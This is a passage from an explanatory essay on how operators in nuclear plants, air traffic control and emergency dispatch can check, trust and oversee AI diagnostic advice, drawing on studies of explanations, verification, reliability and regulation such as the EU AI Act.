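A convincing test could use the two-group comparison suggested for readable models, but with trained operators. To show that explanations help, the operators who saw them would have to reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice. A third group should see equally professional-looking explanations with no information about whether the advice is right. If that group improved just as much, the benefit would come from slowing down or paying more attention, not from the explanation's content. Researchers would also have to repeat the test with a realistic time limit.

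Such a test would be larger than most of those described here. Suppose operators reject 30 per cent of wrong advice without explanations, as in the drone study, and researchers want to detect a rise to 50 per cent with explanations. By a standard calculation, the researchers would need about 93 decisions about wrong advice in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise. If each operator receives six wrong recommendations, each group needs at least 16 operators, and more if some people are consistently better than others at spotting errors.

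Realistic error rates make experiments on this question much harder. If the system is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, each operator has to work through about 120 cases to see six errors. Researchers can shorten the experiment by making the system wrong more often, but operators may then underestimate its reliability, as crews might after drills with too many failures.

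## Checking the advice against the plant

An operator who doubts a model's diagnosis can inspect the model to find out how it reached the diagnosis, or verify the output to find out whether the diagnosis is true. Verifying the output doesn't require knowing how the model reached it. For example, a chemist can check for a tube leak by sampling the water.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they make the answer easier to verify. Its main example is a maze. Someone who learns only that an AI has found a way out must solve the maze to check. If the AI also draws its route, they can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. An explanation can therefore help with a single decision without being faithful to how the software found its answer.

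Fok and Weld list 29 earlier tests of explanations. In all five where the explanation let people verify the answer, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. This was true of only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's advice and confidence scores gave the same benefit without explanations. But Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and did so after the results were published.

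A simple formula shows what a perfect check would be worth. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, and the operator diagnoses a share h of the rest correctly without it, then:

share of correct decisions = a + (1 − a) × h

If a is 0.9 and h is 0.6, the operator reaches 96 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if they follow the AI every time. The gain depends on the operator's own skill, because when advice fails the check, the operator must still diagnose the fault, and has less time to do it.

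Some checks can also confirm an answer but not refute it. If a proposed route through a maze crosses a wall, the route is wrong, but the maze may still have an exit. Fok and Weld expect a route to one exit to be of little help in deciding which of three exits is nearest, whereas the shortest routes to all three would settle it. Choosing between three possible faults is a similar problem, since evidence for a tube leak may fit a pipe break equally well.

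### What a check costs

People may skip a check that takes as much effort as solving the problem themselves. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five maze studies that tested this idea with 731 online participants. In most of the studies, a simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

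The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers. Written directions such as "left, up, right" gave the same route but worked no better than no explanation, presumably because they were tedious to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus for solving a maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents.

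Fifteen participants saw the route change colour where it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. But software that can colour the route this way has already detected the mistake. A plant display could highlight errors this way only where engineers have written a rule to check the output against. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that their explanations were perfect and the stakes were low. Operators in an emergency have a strong reason to check the advice but may not have time to do so.

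Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared three ways of checking an AI's answers about science articles. They gave 162 members of the public the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or a language model's explanation of the answer. About 30 per cent of the AI's answers were wrong.

The researchers report that people in the three groups judged 85.7, 83.1 and 80.8 per cent of answers correctly, and that the differences were not significant. The estimates in the last two rows of the table combine these figures with the acceptance rates, using the same calculation as for the drone alerts.

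| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

People were about eight seconds faster with the written explanation than with the paragraphs, but they caught only half as many errors. This supports Fok and Weld, although the explanations were probably more persuasive than they deserved, because the researchers had instructed the language model to justify each answer and told participants that a different AI would check it. The full text gave the highest accuracy for answers that combined information from several parts of an article, so a short extract can leave out what the reader needs.

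People also seem to value the original evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, most participants named the underlying evidence as their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) appears to describe the same experiment, so it is not independent support.

### A nuclear display with something to check

The diagnostic display that Cho and Lee presented in July 2026 combines explanations of the model with information about the plant. In abnormal situations, it helps the crew decide whether to start an abnormal operating procedure and which one. A yellow panel names the most likely fault and its procedure. Selecting the panel opens a list of other candidates, and if the operator chooses one, the rest of the screen changes to match.

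| Item | What the operator sees | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate faults | Names, with the model's confidence in each | The model |
| Reasons | Plant systems in red, orange or yellow, by their contribution to the diagnosis | The model |
| Entry conditions | True or false for each condition for starting the procedure | The plant, as its sensors measure it |
| Sensor validation | A grey entry for each suspect signal | The instruments |
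| Time to trip | A colour-coded estimate of the time until the reactor shuts down automatically | The plant's expected future |
| Details | Live values, limits and trend graphs | The plant, as its sensors measure it |

The coloured systems are a form of feature attribution, so they help the operator inspect the model. The entry conditions are the best way to verify the advice, because the operator can open the details and compare each live value with its limit. Sensor validation and the time to trip are less straightforward. Cho and Lee write that an AI model generates or supports each item on the display, so these two could also be wrong for reasons the operator can't see.

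The screen shows sensor validation results only when the software finds a fault. This reduces clutter, but a blank space could mean either that the sensors are working or that the software has missed a failure.

Cho and Lee say that the display reduces mental workload and strengthens situation awareness, but they had not yet connected it to a plant simulator or measured these effects with operators.

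### One leak on the display

In an invented case, the display names a tube leak in steam generator B and lists a small pipe leak inside the containment building as the second candidate. The procedure for a tube leak has three entry conditions:

- The water level is falling in the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the coolant under pressure: true.
- The pumps are adding more water than usual to the cooling circuit: true.
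- Radiation in steam line B is above its limit: false.

The display also flags the radiation monitor on steam line B as faulty and estimates 14 minutes until the reactor trips.

The two true conditions are good evidence that the cooling circuit is losing water. They do not show where, because either leak would produce both. The third condition would normally show which leak it is, but its "false" comes from the flagged monitor, so the operator should read it as "unknown".

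Some assumed figures show how much this matters. Before considering the monitor, the operator thinks a tube leak is 80 per cent likely, which is odds of 4 to 1. A working monitor would read normal in 5 per cent of tube leaks of this size and 98 per cent of pipe leaks. A normal reading would then reduce the odds to 4 × 0.05 / 0.98, or about 0.2 to 1, and the probability to 17 per cent. A monitor stuck at normal reads normal for either kind of leak, so the probability stays at 80 per cent.

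The operator next needs a reading that does not depend on the faulty monitor. Radioactive gas from a leaking tube travels with the steam to the condenser, where a separate monitor may detect it. A pipe leak would raise the humidity in the containment building. If the condenser monitor is rising and the building is dry, the operator has good reason to start the tube-leak procedure. If the building is humid and the condenser monitor is normal, a pipe leak is more likely.

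None of this requires knowing how the model works, but some knowledge would help if the flagged sensor were the water-level gauge on steam generator B and the radiation monitor were sound. The normal radiation reading would then be evidence against a tube leak, and the coloured systems might show that the diagnosis depended heavily on that generator. The operator would have reason to suspect that the faulty gauge had caused a wrong diagnosis.

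The trend graphs also matter, since a small or recent leak can leave a condition false. If both the condenser and the building look normal, the fault may not be on the model's list. The estimated 14 minutes are enough to check two more instruments, but perhaps not to wait for a laboratory result. If the reactor trips first, the crew can turn to the symptom-based emergency procedures.

### Projecting the result of an action

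A what-if display simulates what will happen if the operator takes a particular action. In another invented example, a tank's level is 80 centimetres above its safety limit and falling by 5 centimetres a minute, so it will reach the limit in 16 minutes. The display projects that starting a second pump will slow the fall to 2 centimetres a minute, which extends the time to 40 minutes. The operator can check that arithmetic, start the pump, and see within a few minutes whether the level matches the projection.

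But the simulation has to assume a fault, and a wrong diagnosis can still produce a convincing projection. Isolating steam generator B helps to contain radioactivity if one of its tubes is leaking. If the leak is in a pipe, isolating the generator achieves nothing and removes one route for cooling the reactor. A safer display would project the effects of each action under every plausible diagnosis, so the operator could look for an action that helps in all of them.

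Spanish air traffic controllers said they wanted to see a solution's effect before choosing it, but there is little evidence from plants on whether this helps. Athe and colleagues describe NAMAC, an experimental system that bases its recommendations on predictions of how a nuclear plant's state will change. They report no trial of whether seeing the predictions helps operators.

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different kind of forecast for nuclear control rooms. The software simulates the operator's thinking, estimates the probability of human error, and restricts recommendations that exceed a risk threshold. This may prevent slips on a complicated screen, but an operator can still harm the plant by carrying out the wrong action perfectly.

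### Diagnosing the fault before seeing the advice

Operators could also commit to their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which would make agreement between the two stronger evidence that the diagnosis is right. If the operator is right 80 per cent of the time and the model 90 per cent, and their errors are independent, both are right in 72 per cent of cases and both wrong in 2 per cent. If wrong diagnoses are spread evenly over four faults, the two agree on the same wrong one in only 0.5 per cent of cases. They therefore agree in 72.5 per cent of cases, and when they do, they are right 99.3 per cent of the time. If the operator simply adopts the model's diagnosis, the two always agree but are right only 90 per cent of the time.

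In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this approach and two others. They asked 199 online participants to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

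When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the three delaying designs combined. They found the right ingredient in 8 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent for people using the delaying designs and 49 per cent for people without any AI. The delays therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

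Across all the meals, the two approaches were almost equal, at 56 and 57 per cent. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these figures imply that people found the right ingredient in about 72 per cent of cases when correct advice appeared at once and 67 per cent when it was delayed. The delays seem to have reduced over-reliance partly by making people use good advice less. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first is better than simply waiting.

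Experts may react more strongly. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) summarises studies of radiologists who examined X-rays before seeing an AI's advice. The radiologists were less likely to use the advice, even though the AI was more accurate. An experienced plant operator might defend a first diagnosis in the same way. A crew could reduce this risk by writing down two possible faults and the reading that would distinguish them, instead of committing to one diagnosis.

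### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes removing the recommendation altogether. Under his alternative, evaluative AI, the operator considers possible diagnoses and the software presents evidence for and against each. He draws on research showing that experts use intuition to narrow the options and then look for evidence to test them. A system that starts with one answer can make people fixate on it, and its explanation usually supports that answer.

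Le and colleagues put the proposal into practice by calculating a weight of evidence for each observation x and hypothesis h:

weight = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. If a rising water level is eight times as likely with a tube leak as without one, its weight is log 8, or about 2.1. With the figures assumed for the radiation monitor, a normal reading has a weight of log(0.05/0.98), or about −3.0. The two weights add up to about −0.9, which counts against a tube leak.

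Le and colleagues also let the person multiply each weight by a number for its importance. An operator who knows that the monitor is faulty can set its importance to zero, and the total becomes 2.1 in favour of a leak. Adding the weights is valid only if the observations are independent once the fault is known. Two gauges on the same pipe are not, so the display could count the same evidence twice. The probabilities also come from a model, so an operator can use a live gauge to confirm that the level is rising, but not that the weight of 2.1 is right.

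In their experiments, people estimated whether house prices were low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's prediction with the evidence behind it, another saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices without a prediction. The third group made more accurate decisions than the others. It also relied less on wrong predictions than the group that saw the prediction, though it rejected slightly more correct ones. This is encouraging for Miller's proposal, but the participants were lay people, and they did not have to keep a reactor safe at the same time.

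*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the same method in a working tool that shows the evidence for and against different skin-cancer diagnoses. The main obstacle in control rooms is the effort it takes. Miller limits his proposal to infrequent, important decisions with time to explore the options, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) adds that people may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. Responding to a slow leak may meet Miller's conditions, unlike separating two aircraft that are a minute apart. Cho and Lee's display is a compromise, since it offers several candidate diagnoses and some evidence but still puts one first.

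### Late checks, shared sensors and advice that only action can test

Even a good check is not always worth the delay. Let p be the probability that the advice is right, d the share of wrong advice that the check catches, H the harm avoided by catching it, and D the harm from the delay. Ignoring the chance of rejecting good advice, checking pays if:

(1 − p) × d × H > D

Operators have less reason to check a model's advice when the model is very reliable. With p at 0.9, d at 0.8 and H at 100, the left side is 8, so a check is worthwhile if the right side is 5. If a better model raises p to 0.97, the left side falls to 2.4 and the same check is no longer worthwhile.

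Checking entry conditions can show that the model has misinterpreted correct readings, but not that a gauge both the model and the operator rely on is faulty. A second gauge may not help, since two level gauges connected to the same blocked pipe can fail together. The strongest check uses a different kind of measurement, such as radioactivity to test a diagnosis based on water level.

Some advice can be verified only by acting on it. For example, a dispatcher may not know whether a patient's heart has stopped until the ambulance arrives, and an ambulance cannot be sent in stages. When an action can be taken in small, reversible steps, the first step can serve as a test. An operator can add a little cooling water and watch the level.

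## Testing and regulation as substitutes for the operator's own inspection

Operators can check an AI's advice against the plant only if they have the time and the instruments. Otherwise they depend on checks that other people made beforehand, as most people do with medicines. Aspirin plainly relieved pain, so doctors prescribed it for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked.

The ethicist Alex London argues that hospitals should judge AI in much the same way. *Diffused responsibility*, which examines who answers for decisions made with clinical AI, reports his point that doctors' own decisions mix experience, association and causal evidence, so they may be no easier to explain than a model's. London considers evidence that a model is accurate and reliable more important than an explanation of how it works, and he warns that an interpretable model can sometimes mislead its users.

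The comparison with medicine suits dispatch services better than nuclear plants. Medicine relies on trials partly because nobody understands many diseases well enough to predict what a drug will do. Dispatch services are in a similar position and can also run trials. Engineers understand the flow of heat and water in a reactor far better, so a plant loses more by accepting a diagnosis without reasons. It also can't run a randomised trial on real accidents.

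### A reliable process as grounds for belief

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, give the argument a general form, which they call computational reliabilism. They were writing about computer simulations, which have too many steps for a person to inspect. If scientists had to check every step before believing a result, they could believe hardly any of their simulations. Durán and Formanek propose a different condition:

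if a reliable process m leads person S to believe p, then S is justified in believing p

Here p might be "a tube is leaking in steam generator B" and m the diagnostic model. A process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones, so one success shows very little. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for reliability:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the software correctly solves the equations its designers chose, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real system.
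- Robustness analysis, which checks whether models built in different ways give the same result.
- The history of successes and failures in use.
- Expert knowledge, which is weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Each source of evidence has to be reliable too. A test on simulated accidents is only as good as the evidence that the simulator behaves like the plant, and that evidence depends on measurements from instruments that must also be reliable. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain ends.

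In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and warns against treating accuracy as sufficient. His example is a neural network that two computer scientists trained on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. It scored 0.954 on a common measure of how well a model ranks one group above another, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the scientists retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as evidence that it had not simply memorised the photographs.

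Durán still denies that anyone could justifiably call a person a criminal on this basis, because facial traits alone don't justify the belief. The score needs support from scientific knowledge, sound coding practice and criticism by specialists. In a plant, the operator's justification would therefore depend on much work by other people, most of which the operator will never see.

### Tests are thinnest where operators most need them

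Durán prefers to define reliability by how a system would perform over an appropriate range of cases, whether or not they have happened. This lets engineers claim that a model is reliable in accidents the plant has never had, but they still need evidence for the claim. Twenty drills without an error, as calculated earlier, are still consistent with an error rate of almost 14 per cent.

Average reliability may also be the wrong standard. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, discusses a model that detected Covid in chest X-rays partly from the space above the patients' shoulders, which happened to differ between the two collections of training images. He argues that even if such a model were usually right, its users would not know that a given diagnosis was correct. He compares trusting a diagnosis on that basis to blaming a bus company for a crash only because it runs 80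 per cent of the city's buses.

His proposed test comes from the theory of knowledge, where a belief is "safe" if it could not easily have been wrong. Someone who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock at 8:14 has a true belief but not a safe one, because they would have been wrong had they looked a minute later.

An operator can't check during a leak whether a diagnosis holds up under small changes in conditions, but a developer can do so beforehand. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 200 simulated accidents. The developer reruns each one 50 times with small changes, such as a slightly larger break or a noisier sensor. If the diagnosis stays correct every time in 180 accidents but fails at least once in the other 20, then 20 of the original successes were fragile, which the model's perfect score didn't show. Crews could then learn which accidents those were.

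Vandenburgh goes too far in requiring knowledge before anyone acts on a model's output. Under the rule for following an alert, a dispatcher can be right to act on an alert that is probably false. But the dispatcher still needs a roughly correct probability, and a fragile model can't provide that when conditions change.

Reliability doesn't settle disagreements between operator and model either. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects to deferring to whichever is right more often, because which one that is can depend on the cases compared. In the earlier invented example, the model was right in 90 of 100 disturbances, but in only two of the ten with a failed sensor, where the operator could diagnose six. An operator who deferred to the model because of its overall record would be right less often in those ten than one who relied on their own diagnosis.

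### Making up for missing test evidence

Developers can add evidence from simulation, provided that the test doesn't just repeat the training. Durán and Formanek describe a comparison of two epidemic models for Italy, one that simulated individual people and one that tracked populations linked by travel. When models this different agree, the result is less likely to come from the peculiarities of either.

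A plant could test its diagnostic model on accident runs from a second simulator that a different team wrote with different approximations. A model that had learned quirks of the first simulator should do noticeably worse on the second. This test would miss any mistake that both teams made.

A plant can also limit where the model operates and what it may recommend, which Bye calls confinement. For a model that advises operators, the most useful limit may be on its output. If the model can only select from procedures that the plant has already approved, it can choose the wrong one but can't invent a dangerous action. However, Bye asks what criteria would show that a system is confined, and doesn't expect a fixed answer to where the control loop begins. A tool that searches event reports moves inside the loop if the plant connects it to a display that advises operators, even though its software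 hasn't changed.

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs can alert operators when conditions are outside the tested range. Suppose 50 of 10,000 disturbances are unlike anything in the tests, and the monitor flags 45 of them along with 2 per cent of the rest. Fewer than one in five of the 244 flags would be genuine. The false flags would matter little if each one only sent the crew back to the procedures it would have used anyway. The five unflagged cases are more worrying, because a crew used to the monitor may take the absence of a flag as reassurance. The developer also can measure the monitor's detection rate only on unfamiliar cases that somebody thought to simulate.

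The best protection for a reactor is a safety system that doesn't depend on the AI. Bye notes that emergency shutdown systems traditionally rely on diverse equipment, analogue backups and formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets its specification. If the AI leads the crew into a dangerous mistake in one emergency in 100, and the safety system fails once in 10,000 demands, both happen in one emergency in a million.

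That figure holds only if the failures are independent. If one AI error in 100 has a cause that also disables the safety system, such as a fault in a shared level sensor, the combined rate rises a hundredfold, to about one in 10,000.

Operators can also turn an AI's error into a real one by acting on its advice. They could be persuaded to cut back the emergency cooling, the same mistake the crew made at Three Mile Island. A plant could reduce this danger by requiring operators to check a reading that the AI does not use before they override a safety system on its advice.

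Airliners also have a safeguard that is independent of the controller's tools: onboard equipment that detects an approaching aircraft and signals the pilots to climb or descend. An ambulance service has nothing comparable for a patient whose call the dispatcher misjudged, unless the caller rings again. But dispatch systems can be tested on far more real emergencies. Reactors have strong independent protection but little test evidence, so no single standard of proof suits both reactors and dispatch.

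### How air traffic controllers come to trust their tools

Air traffic controllers' trust in their equipment already depends partly on testing by others. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed controllers in two British operations rooms and trainees in simulators, and talked to 12 controllers and several instructors in sessions of about an hour. Their study is part of a project in which NATS and its partners are developing AI agents to direct traffic.

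Air traffic controllers work in "watches", groups of controllers, assistants and engineers who share the same shifts. Each controller is responsible for a sector. Before an aircraft crosses into the next sector, the two controllers agree on its heading and altitude, and handing it over differently counts as bad controlling. Formal rules support these agreements. Controllers need a licence and must qualify for the sectors they work, and separation standards set how close aircraft may come to each other. Members of a watch also get to know one another's skills, which one controller said improved the whole system.

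The controllers' trust in their software was more qualified. One said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool displayed were never conflicts, so controllers had to get good at dismissing the false ones. Another thought a tool was right about 90 per cent of the time and remembered the situations in which it had been wrong. Controllers also share tips about the tools, and different watches use them in different ways.

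Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge "trust contours", a sense of where a tool deserves more or less trust. This is close to what Lee and See call resolution. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that an AI tool can be useful without being perfect, as long as controllers can recognise its trust contours.

This is a believable account of how experienced people work with imperfect software, but the study did not measure how often controllers dismissed a genuine alert. Collisions are so rare that a bad habit of dismissing alerts could last for years without consequence. Controllers also learn from heavy daily traffic, whereas a nuclear crew may never see its diagnostic model used in a real accident.

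### What an AI would need to join them

Procter and Rouncefield want controllers to train with AI agents and learn their strengths and weaknesses. They also want explanations that help controllers connect an agent's behaviour to the circumstances. The arrangement they describe suggests several more conditions:

- Someone would have to approve the agent for each sector, as happens with controllers, because good results in one sector say little about another with different routes.
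- Watches would have to learn when the agent had been wrong, including when nobody followed its advice, and pass this on to other watches.
- If the agent agreed a handover with a neighbouring sector, a named controller would have to stand by the agreement.
- Controllers would need regular practice without the agent, so that switching it off remained a realistic choice.

Updates are a particular problem because they can suddenly change where a model is reliable. *A moving target* uses the term "update opacity" for cases in which even experts cannot explain why a new version gives a different output for the same input. Suppose the old version of a model is right in 90 of 100 test cases. The new version corrects seven of its errors but gets four cases wrong that the old one got right. The score rises to 93, but anyone who had learned to rely on the model in those four cases is now worse off.

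*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* cites research in which people working with a model performed worse after an update and recovered only as they relearned its behaviour. Staff in a busy dispatch room might do that in weeks, but a nuclear crew might first meet one of the four changed cases during an accident. The vendor should therefore list every test case in which the diagnosis changed, and crews should drill on those cases before the new version goes live.

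### What the rules ask of the operator

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit rules on human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a high-risk system must allow the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system safely. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 13 requires instructions for use that cover the system's accuracy and known risks, and Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

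The Act therefore requires that operators know the system's limits and can override it, but not that they understand the model's calculation. Even so, the duty to enable correct interpretation could require more than displaying a diagnosis. Two competent people must usually confirm a remote biometric identification separately before anyone acts on it, but the Act has no such rule for a diagnosis in a power station.

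These duties will not apply to critical infrastructure until 2 December 2027, because a July 2026 amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Even then, they will not cover every control room. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. That list omits air traffic, railways and chemical plants, though other rules may cover them. The page gives the example of an AI that controls fire alarms in a data centre. It is less clear whether a model that only advises an operator counts as a safety component, and the Commission's guidelines are still in draft. The Act separately lists systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for dispatch, according to a summary by INNOQ, a software consultancy.

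Much will depend on how authorities test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a display has an override button and a warning about automation bias, but only an experiment could show whether operators press the button when the advice is wrong. Participants in the drone study were free to reject any verdict, yet they accepted at least 70 per cent of the wrong ones.

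Fennedy and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency separates operational explainability, which is for end users such as air traffic controllers, from development explainability, which is for designers and auditors. The agency defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. A controller might therefore need only a short reason, while an auditor might study the model for weeks. Fennedy and colleagues give the example of a tool that reports converging flight paths at 30,000 feet in five minutes but doesn't show its internal logic. The definition requires more than a list of limits, but it doesn't require controllers to understand the whole model, and it doesn't cover overriding the AI.

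The US, UK and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint guidance on AI in 2024, which creates no new legal duties. The regulators relate the risk of an AI system to its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. They expect developers to build on existing nuclear safety practice and take human factors into account. The guidance does not include a general rule that operators must understand a model's calculation. Under this approach, what operators need to understand or override would depend on the safety case for the particular system.

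Bye similarly thinks that verification and validation requirements should be the same whatever technology a system uses, and should cover the system together with its users. He also asks whether there can be human oversight without human insight. Such oversight is probably possible for a model that controls one tank and is backed by an independent safety system, but an operator who has to reject a wrong diagnosis needs at least enough insight to suspect that it is wrong.

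In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies and several partners published voluntary principles for using AI in industrial control systems. They advise companies to educate staff about AI's risks, keep people responsible for decisions and provide ways for equipment to fail safely. Following this advice would mean knowing the AI's limits and keeping control of it more than understanding the model. The assurance company DNV, which would profit from more testing, called in 2026 for structured assurance and monitoring of AI in energy networks. According to OE Digital, DNV thought that concerns about data, governance and model behaviour were still keeping AI systems from moving beyond pilot projects.

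### Who answers for the decision

Suppose an operator has a few minutes to decide, using only what is on the screen, whether to follow the model's advice and isolate steam generator B. If the operator follows the advice and the leak turns out to be in a pipe, investigators will ask why the operator didn't check. If the operator rejects the advice and it turns out to be right, they will ask why anyone ignored a system with such a good record.

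People usually blame someone for a decision only if that person could have acted differently and could have known better. An override button lets an operator act differently, but the AI's opacity makes it harder for the operator to know better. It would therefore be unfair to blame an operator for missing a flaw that nobody could have seen from the control room.

It is fair to ask about what the operator could see, including whether they noticed that the display had flagged a sensor, compared the entry conditions with the live readings if there was time, and followed the plant's instructions about when to act on an alert. A reasonable standard is whether a competent operator with the same information and time might have made the same choice. That standard should apply equally to accepting and rejecting advice. If operators get into trouble only for rejecting it, their right to override it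 has little practical effect.

Judging operators this way leaves part of the responsibility with people who had more time to decide. The vendor chose the tests, the plant decided when crews should follow the model, and a manager may have installed an update without retraining anyone. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had not chosen its classification criteria, training or equipment either. Each person involved can blame another, so before an emergency the plant needs to name who is responsible for each decision.

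Bye suggests, as a possibly "too wild idea", that a language model could randomly mix good and bad advice to keep operators alert. This could be useful training in a simulator, but in a live control room it would be unfair to blame an operator for following deliberately wrong advice from the plant's own system.

Fair judgement also needs a good record, and the air traffic controllers interviewed wanted explanations for reports more than for any other purpose. The system should log its version, the readings it received and exactly what the operator saw. Investigators can then rerun the case and compute as many explanations as they like, but they should keep these separate from the record of what was on the screen. Otherwise an explanation that took a week to produce may look like something the operator saw and ignored.
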